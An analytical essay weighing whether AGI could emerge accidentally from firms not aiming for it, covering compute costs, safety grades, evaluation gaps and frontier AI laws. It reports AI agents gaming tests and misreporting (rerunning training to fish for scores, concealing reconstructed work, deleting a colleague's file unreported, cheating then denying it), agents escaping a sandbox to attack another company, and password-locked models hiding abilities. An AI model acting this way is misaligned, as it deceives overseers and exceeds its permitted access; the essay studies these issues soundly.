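It is tempting to extend these trends and conclude that an advertising firm will be able to train today's best model in a few years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a reason for caution. They describe the advantage of a new method over an old one as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with

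C ÷ f(C)

If f(C) is 10 everywhere, the new method saves every developer 90% of their compute. But if f(C) grows with C, a developer with a large budget gains more than one with a small budget.

The researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than 90%. The large exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

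Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage for early Transformers. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale by correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. All the other improvements in the calculation contributed a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 3,400-fold improvement, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress in algorithms might come to 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

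Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both studies. After the first, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, quoted him as saying that each year more users gain access to levels of performance that were previously out of reach. The second study concludes that better algorithms have helped large builders more than small ones. Both can be true, because a user can benefit from a cheaper model without being able to build one.

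The main consequence for accidental development is that measured algorithmic progress may not lower future costs. Byrnes imagines that developers adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. The gap between Transformers and LSTMs would widen as the models grew, so the method behind the eight-month figure would keep showing algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018. A firm waiting for the best Transformer to become a thousand times cheaper would save only on hardware.

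The real world isn't that extreme, as nanochat shows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future, which seems about right. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million weights and ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI notes that they had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the improvement usually credited to algorithms.

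Developers can get better data through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In Epoch AI's example, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation lets later developers reproduce an existing ability with far less compute and doesn't help a developer reach it first.

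The same is largely true of falling costs in general. If everybody uses the same methods, each saving also helps the laboratories, which will reach any given threshold of compute before an advertising firm does. A firm with less money needs a better method to get there first.

### The models anyone can download

A firm that doesn't need to be first can avoid most of the cost by starting from open weights. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models on sale, and further behind laboratories' unreleased models. A difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into time. If one model fails twice as many tasks as another, the difference might matter a great deal in an agent that must complete fifty steps in a row, and hardly at all in one that drafts emails for a person to check.

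Further training is cheap compared with the original training. The model in the earlier example had 100 billion weights and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion word-pieces. If a firm downloaded it and trained it on another billion word-pieces about trading, the same rule of thumb gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is a ten-thousandth of the original amount, so if the original training cost $100 million, the firm would pay about $10,000 for the compute. Reinforcement learning would add to this, because the model makes many attempts at each task, but the firm would still avoid nearly all the expense of the original training. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may not cover additions this small.

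A modest amount of training on trading data could close a small gap between the open model and AGI, but is unlikely to close a large one. So the chance that a firm makes AGI by accident from a downloaded model depends mainly on how close the publisher had already come.

### A brain in a box in a basement

All of this assumes that AGI will come from large language models or something like them. Byrnes doesn't think it will. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core" of intelligence, and that someone will eventually find a quite different learning method that has it. His evidence is the human brain, whose basic design must be simple enough for our genes to specify, yet has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets without being redesigned for each.

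Byrnes makes several guesses about the new method, and they would change premise 2 completely if they were right:

- One gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch.
- Once the method did anything impressive, people would need at most about 30 person-years of further work to get from there to superintelligence.
- This last stretch would take two years at the most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run went the whole way.
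- Tens of thousands of people or groups would be able to train such an AI once they knew the method.

In 2025 he expected all this to be probably 5 to 25 years away.

Most of the researchers who worry Byrnes are trying to build a more powerful kind of AI, so they are not developing AGI by accident. But he expects their work to look unimpressive until very near the end, and before then it might be good only for toy demonstrations or a few niche uses. He mentions robotics as a field that might already be making money from an early version. A robotics firm that wanted a machine to unload lorries could then carry out the training run that produces AGI. Large budgets would no longer protect the laboratories' lead, and the firm would have no reason to expect anything unusual. This scenario is the strongest support for the version of the argument in which accidental AGI arrives first.

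Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He expects developers to find a weaker version of any new method first, and to combine it with language models. An early version would also be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match a top expert. Someone with a huge cluster of chips could run it long before anyone could do so on a gaming chip. Greenblatt therefore expects a larger group to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could build AGI in a basement.

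He also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. He says someone could explain the essentials of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet the field needed many years of research to develop them. Programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

Another commenter argued that evolution improves things only in small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements. A third replied that people developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. Byrnes answered that early versions can certainly be worse, but a method that can't yet do anything beyond existing AI will attract little attention. The period between attracting attention and reaching superintelligence could still be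 short.

The disagreement is about whether an early version would show enough promise for a laboratory to try it at scale. If it did, the laboratories' chips would give them an enormous advantage, but otherwise they might ignore it, in which case their chips wouldn't matter. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare among very profitable technologies. His examples of such breakthroughs include nuclear chain reactions, Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. The nuclear example fits Greenblatt's account better than Byrnes's, because Szilard and others saw the promise of fission almost immediately, and the people with the largest budget then built the bomb.

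Laboratories could also search through unpromising ideas more easily now. Byrnes compared the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. If finding the method is a similar problem, the organisations with the strongest AI are the most likely to solve it.

### Could AI do the research for a firm?

The firm in the basement might have AI too. An advertising company could rent a team of agents, tell them to improve its program, and leave them to do research that nobody at the company understands. If the agents could invent new training methods, the rented model would supply the knowledge, and the company would no longer need researchers who know enough to make AGI on purpose. Manfred's objection would then be much weaker.

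*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recently published training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two AI models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as the human one had. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

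Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of its improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. Sol's version also trained much more slowly, and when Owen and Bye allowed for this and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their reports played this down or left it out. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

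The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. Astra performed best, by partly reconstructing the human technique from memory without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

This is only one task, and the scores are much better than they were a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* may explain how both findings can be true. Agents now make good progress when success is easy to check, but two case studies found them much weaker at open-ended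 research.

A company that only wants more clicks can easily check whether it is getting them, so its agents might do better than those in Epoch AI's test. But they would be looking for whatever raised clicks, and a simple trick could work as well as a new theory of learning. Misleading reports would also often convince an advertising company without expert researchers that its agents had made a breakthrough when they had only been lucky.

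The laboratories would have the same agents, usually earlier and in much larger numbers. If AI becomes able to invent the missing methods, it will probably invent them first for the people who built it and are asking it to.

### The first AGI and later ones

The first-arrival version therefore needs a rather unlikely combination: a cheap method must exist, the person who finds it must be pursuing something other than AGI, and the laboratories must fail to use it first. If the chances were 20%, 25% and 20%, each conditional on the earlier ones, the combined chance would be 1%. These figures are only illustrative, and someone who finds Byrnes convincing would put the first much higher. But many of the people working on new methods hope to build general intelligence, which counts against the second condition even for that reader. Another firm could also complete a nearly general model before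 its maker does, though it would have to do so in the few months before the laboratory finished the model itself.

The later-arrival version assumes much less, because the laboratories will already have shown that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it. Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train. Using the estimates above, a developer could train an equally capable system for $1 million after about three years if Epoch AI's best guess is right, after seven at the rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, or after ten if the compute required only halves every year. Thousands of companies could afford that. Even if algorithms stopped improving, distillation and open weights would lower the cost for anyone starting from an existing model.

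Premise 2 also requires the means to spread before the world has defences, and the delay weakens that part of the argument. A developer who has to train from scratch arrives years after the laboratories, which gives everyone else time to prepare. Someone who starts from open weights may arrive only months later, which makes that route more worrying, although people with good defences would still have a lead and far more computing power.

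A firm could complete an AGI by accident this way only for a limited time. While open models are far from general, a little extra training and a few tools won't turn one into AGI, and once somebody publishes a finished AGI, there is nothing left to develop by accident. The period in between might last only a year or two if open models improve quickly, but it could last much longer if developers stop publishing their best models just short of AGI.

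## Do developers without that aim take fewer precautions?

Premise 3 holds that developers who aren't trying to build AGI take fewer precautions than those who are. This seems plausible, because people who set out to build AGI have usually heard that it might be dangerous, whereas a firm that wants better advertisements has no reason to look into the danger. But anyone who wants AGI also has a reason to hurry, and a firm that sells an ordinary product has customers who may complain when it goes wrong. Researchers have looked fairly closely at the precautions of deliberate developers and hardly at all at everyone else's.

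### Seventy-two projects that wanted AGI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project in the world that was openly working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. According to GCRI, the search covered 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings and ordinary web searches. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search, adding Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. It also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from better searching.

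They then read what each project had published about safety and gave it one of four labels. An "active" project did dedicated work on AGI safety. A "moderate" one acknowledged the problem but did no such work, and a "dismissive" one argued that the concerns were mistaken. If they couldn't tell, they wrote "unspecified".

| Engagement with safety | The 45 projects found in 2017 | All 70 now known to have been active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
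|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

Only a quarter of the projects in 2020 were visibly working on safety. Some of the 38 projects labelled "unspecified" may have done so privately, but at least half of them would need to have done so for most projects to be active. The standard for "active" was also low, since any dedicated safety work qualified, even if the project's leaders also called the concerns misguided.

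Fitzgerald and colleagues saw three clusters in the data. Some companies said they wanted to benefit humanity and worked on safety. A group of academic projects wanted to advance knowledge and did no safety work. The third cluster was mostly small companies that had various goals and also did no safety work. The contrast between companies and universities was modest, though. Nineteen of the 42 purely corporate projects at least acknowledged the problem, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

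All 72 projects aimed at AGI, so the survey has no data on developers without that aim. It does show that developers can aim at AGI without taking precautions. Premise 3 could still be true, because presumably almost no spam companies work on AGI safety, while a quarter of the surveyed projects did. Counting every project equally also makes deliberate developers look worse than they were, because a developer's precautions matter in proportion to its chance of succeeding, and 53 of the 72 projects had about 15 staff or fewer. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest, were collaborating on safety research.

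The survey left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to check. Fitzgerald and colleagues also classed the research group Google Brain as mainly working on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped to invent the Transformer in 2017. So even a thorough list of projects that aim to build AGI can miss some of the work that leads to it.

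The data are also history. The search ended in September 2020, before Anthropic existed.

### Grades for nine companies

The nearest thing to a successor is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Only three of the nine companies it covers had a project on the 2020 list. A panel of seven experts, including David Krueger and Stuart Russell, graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On "existential safety", the area closest to the usual fears about AGI, the index gave no company more than a D+ and failed six.

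Developers that openly aim to build AGI therefore received grades ranging from C+ to F. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek, which was founded to pursue AGI, has not published one. xAI has a framework, but the panel found no procedure linking its test results to decisions about releasing a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

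Mistral, a French company, is the closest of the nine to a developer that isn't aiming for AGI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he believed in neither God nor AGI. Mistral came last, and the panel reported that its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. This is what we would expect if premise 3 is true, but Mistral is only one company. Its aim is also debatable, because it sells general-purpose models and keeps making them more capable, much like the company that says it only builds office assistants.

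The better grades deserve somewhat less weight because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Several frameworks also lack measurable thresholds or independent audits, and OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. However, the panel graded companies against absolute standards, while premise 3 only compares developers who aim to build AGI with those who don't. Even a weakened pledge may be a stronger precaution than any an advertising firm has considered.

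### How often agents cheat

A company's policies are an imperfect guide to how its models behave, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely any model works in practice. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures behaviour more directly. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

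| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.8% and 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

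The test measures how models behave, and a low rate of cheating can have several causes, so the table doesn't reliably rank developers by how much they care about safety. A developer might have trained its model to be honest in general, or only to avoid the kinds of trick that such tests look for, or the model might behave better when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind was pursuing AGI when it made both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%. An agent's own intention is just as hard to establish, since an agent that deletes a colleague's file may have misjudged whether anyone needed it.

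A good score for one model also doesn't mean that its developer has always been careful. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest rate of cheating.

The table also has no row for an advertising firm's agent. The developers that Gray Swan tests sell general models, so the results can't show whether firms with narrower aims do worse. They are more useful for helping such a firm choose a supplier.

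### Does wanting AGI make developers less careful?

If several companies believe that the first to build AGI will gain an enormous advantage, each falls behind whenever it stops to test and the others don't. A firm that doesn't know it is close to AGI doesn't have this reason to hurry, though it may still rush for ordinary commercial reasons.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, says that Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The day after the statement was published, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a public share offering, which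 gives it a good deal to lose by slowing down.

The number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's precautions, because the signatories object to different things. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, fears human extinction. Guillaume Verdon is best known for wanting AI to develop faster, and may care more about the statement's complaint that Anthropic lobbies for regulation that suits it. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic first for safety four months before he signed. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the most careful of several competing companies may still be moving too fast.

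Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. By September he had concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly.

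In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he gives two main reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the security around the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. He says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it.

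Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but doubts that it goes nearly far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, the group thinks an international agreement would probably be needed as well.

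The delay is evidence for both sides. Even Anthropic, the top-ranked company, had judged that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next generation of models. But it did check, and it accepted a delay to address the problem. An advertising firm that didn't know it was building AGI would not postpone a product for six weeks to guard against it. Competition can weaken a deliberate developer's precautions, perhaps badly, but a firm that has never heard of the danger would have taken none against it in the first place. Racing would reverse premise 3 only if it left the laboratories with almost no precautions, or made them skip checks that an ordinary software firm would carry out routinely.

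### Precautions against other dangers

Some of those routine checks are serious. Trading firms commonly limit how much a program may lose and keep a switch that stops it. These checks guard against failures like the one at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in August 2012, when faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Being ready to stop a system also matters for AGI, and trading firms may practise this more often than some laboratories do.

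However, the switch responds to losses, and a trading program that became general would probably raise profits. Security is similarly limited. A bank keeps intruders out of its own systems, but it may pay much less attention to what its program could do to other people's systems.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is one of the few sources that cover organisations outside the laboratories. It finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that this work isn't keeping pace with the spread of AI. It also notes disagreement about whether the company that develops a system or the customer that buys it should be responsible for what it does. Each could easily assume that the other had done the testing. Even an excellent policy may not address AGI. A firm might protect its customers' privacy scrupulously but never check whether its program had learned to do anything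 beyond its intended task.

So premise 3 is most convincing for precautions that make sense only to someone who expects general ability, such as testing a trading program for skill at hacking or persuasion. It is much less convincing for precautions that any competent business takes to protect its money and customers.

### Friendly, or friendly-looking?

Customer demand might also make an AGI friendly even if its developer is careless. In 2015 a commenter called TheAncientGeek, replying to hairyfigment's list of eight routes, argued that an AGI that grew out of something like Siri would probably be friendly, because the market selects friendly agents. The commenter thought this was almost an argument against building AGI in an isolated laboratory, since that would lose the friendliness that commercial assistants had already acquired.

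Another commenter, gjm, answered that the market selects "friendly-looking agents". Businesses have sold people mortgages they couldn't repay, and wine containing poisonous chemicals that taste nice. gjm did not want a process like that to create superintelligent agents.

TheAncientGeek replied that the products in these examples don't choose to be unfriendly and are too simple to pretend. If software works against its user, the seller made it that way. This is an old problem with familiar remedies. Customers can prefer agents that nobody has rigged, or governments can regulate the sellers.

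This was a sensible answer about the software of 2015, but it relied on agents being too simple to hide what they do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. One needn't believe that a model has motives to see the difficulty this creates for a customer, who can only react to what they notice:

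complaints = number of jobs × share in which the agent cheats × share of the cheating that customers notice

Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs and cheats in 4% of them, and customers notice a tenth of the cheating and complain. The firm gets 40 complaints. It could cut them to 20 by making the agent cheat half as often, or by making the cheating half as noticeable. A manager who watches only the complaints can't tell which change happened, and a training process that rewards satisfied customers rewards both equally. Public tests help because testers look for cheating that customers miss, and buyers can then choose the better agent, as TheAncientGeek hoped.

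Markets do even less to encourage precautions when the customer isn't the one at risk. A person who asks an assistant for advice suffers if the advice is bad, but spam programs are bought by spammers, and the people who receive the spam don't choose which program succeeds. The same is largely true of advertising. In both cases the market rewards skill at influencing people, which hairyfigment thought could grow without arousing suspicion.

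### Precautions that come with somebody else's model

A firm that builds on a laboratory's model benefits from some of the laboratory's precautions even if it takes none itself. The laboratory will often have tested the model for dangerous abilities and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If the firm rents the model, the laboratory can also monitor how the firm uses it and cut off access. This weakens premise 3 a good deal, because an advertising or trading firm is far more likely to reach general ability by building on such a model than by training one from scratch. A firm with no interest in safety could be better protected than a careless developer that is trying to build general intelligence and trains its own models.

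How much protection the firm gets depends on its supplier. Gray Swan's tests are designed to tempt agents to cheat, so cheating is probably less common in everyday work, but a firm that picked Gemini 3.8 Flash would start with much less protection than one that picked GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that wants to alter a model's weights freely needs one it can download, and the four open-weight models tested cheated more often than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's current leading models.

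The firm may then undo some of the caution its model inherited, because further training adjusts the same weights that hold that caution. Training a model to write better advertisements could make it less careful without anyone wanting that. A firm that rewards its agent for clicks could also easily teach it to cheat, since there are many ways to get clicks without interesting anyone in the product. According to Faisal, Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. A laboratory that has read the research at least knows what to test for after training.

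Even if the firm doesn't change the model's weights, the laboratory's test results may no longer apply, because the laboratory tested the model with a particular set of tools and instructions. If the firm adds a long-term memory, access to its customer records and permission to spend money, nobody will have tested the resulting system unless the firm does. Additions like these can make a model much more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

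Protection can also weaken when the firm does nothing. When a laboratory finds a fault in a model it rents out, it can fix it for every customer or move them all to a newer version. But a downloaded copy keeps the fault until someone at the firm learns of it and decides that replacing the copy is worth the effort.

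## Would anyone notice in time?

A firm that never tests its program for dangerous abilities might still hear about them from a customer, an outside tester or a regulator. Premise 4 is that nobody will notice in time to add the missing precautions. The time available depends on what the firm does with the program. It can switch off a trading program on its own computers the day someone finds a problem, but it can't recall a model whose weights strangers have already downloaded.

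### What a test can miss

Testers have to decide what to look for, and a trading firm has no reason to test whether its program could write a convincing letter to a bank clerk. Anthropic found out how good Mythos Preview was at hacking partly because it already had tests for hacking.

Even a tester who picks the right subject learns less from a failure than from a success. A model that breaks into a computer once can clearly do it. If it fails, the tester may have worded the request badly, supplied the wrong tools or given up too early. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 1% of attempts. The chance that a tester sees no success in 100 attempts is

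0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and the tester might then reasonably report that the model can't do the task. If people made a million attempts after release, about 10,000 would succeed.

To study how hard it is to draw out a hidden ability, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the full ability, and reinforcement learning often worked where the researchers could score the answers. The locks were artificial, and it isn't clear how often ordinary training hides an ability this well. But a tester who only asked questions, without the password, would have badly underestimated these models, and one who wanted to train the ability back needed good examples or a way to score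 answers. A firm that doesn't suspect its program can hack won't have prepared examples of hacking or a way to score it.

### Gemini at the Mathematical Olympiad

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, in March 2025. In July the testing site MathArena gave it the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The model could write 32 answers to each problem and submit the best one. It got about 32% of the marks, too few even for a bronze medal.

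Within a week of the contest, two outside researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had got the same model to solve five of the six problems, enough for gold, without changing its weights. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes their method, a loop of carefully written prompts. The model writes a proof and tries to improve it. A second prompt then makes it act as a strict examiner and list the errors, which it then corrects. The loop continues until the proof has passed the examination several times. With the same method, Grok-4 and GPT-5, which had earned 21% and 38% of the marks without it, each solved five of the six problems.

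MathArena's test was serious, but it greatly underestimated what a customer could get out of Gemini with well-chosen instructions. Olympiad problems are harmless, though, and Google already knew that its models were good at mathematics, since another version of Gemini had won an official gold at the same contest.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most of the techniques it covers, such as tools and better prompts, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the tests they helped with, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A careful developer could allow for this by leaving a safety margin or retesting old models whenever better tools come out, but a firm that didn't test its models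 to begin with will do neither.

### Why an AGI might be hard to overlook

General ability is worth a lot of money, so a company whose model has it will usually want to know. If an office assistant became good at negotiating with suppliers, customers would start using it for that, and the seller would advertise the skill. Users also begin probing a popular model within hours of release. A company's own testers would probably miss an ability that shows up once in 10,000 attempts, but a million users who each tried once would see it about 100 times. Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test the leading laboratories' models for the abilities they find most worrying.

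It's also hard for a program to be usefully general without anyone noticing. A trading program that can only place buy and sell orders can't write a letter or repair software, whatever its network has learned. To do either, it would need a way to send messages or run code, and the engineers who provided one would have a good chance of seeing what the program did with it. If the firm had started from a language model, which is more likely, any employee could ask the program to do something unrelated to trading.

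These points are much stronger for products than for private systems. Outsiders can't probe the programs of a trading firm or an intelligence agency, and a firm keeps quiet about whatever is making it money. Its own managers may not ask many questions either. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, had hidden losses of more than £800 million. His managers were delighted with the profits he reported, though they were implausibly large for the low-risk trading he was supposed to be doing.

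Somebody would very likely notice that a widely used product had become general. They would be less likely to add precautions unless somebody else forced them to. People who notice a new ability may see it only as good news, and never ask what else an assistant that negotiates well could talk people into.

### Europe's threshold

A firm may not know what its model can do, but it knows how much computing it has paid for, and the European Union's AI Act relies on this. Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, the European Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the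 Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and it must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so its developer would have to notify someone only if the model were about twice as large. DeepSeek-V3's training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $5.6 million. At that rate, reaching the threshold would cost about $17 million. An advertising company could spend that much without intending to build AGI, and it would then have to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

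This is a good answer to premise 4 as long as the model counts as general-purpose. The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, so the developer's intentions don't matter. However, under the rough rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A program that only issues trading orders would not fit that rule, however general its network had become. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but in that case somebody has to notice the model first.

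### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. The statute's text on Counsel Stack defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of its law to affect AI governance worldwide.

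The Californian law defines the models it covers partly as those "designed for generality of output", and these may be its most important words for accidental development. A trading firm's lawyer could argue that the firm designed its program for trading and that the program merely turned out to be general. A court might not accept this, particularly if the firm had trained the program on a broad range of text. The European definition leaves much less room for the argument.

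The same words and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its main duties fall on developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a framework for finding abilities that could cause a catastrophe, use the results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, and pay for an independent audit every year. A licensed outside organisation would assess the safety work of developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that these developers would keep all the duties of the smaller ones.

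The FRONTIER Act deliberately leaves out small developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaving startups alone.

The rule on internal use would help with private systems, since a trading firm may never release its program. The rule for updating the threshold would not help, because the regulator could only raise the threshold. It would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP now would take only 10²⁶ in about 17 months. The EU's Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction.

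Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. It also describes two rival proposals. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, says the bill is for oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Approval before release would give officials a chance to find what the developer had missed, but a firm that never released its model would not need approval.

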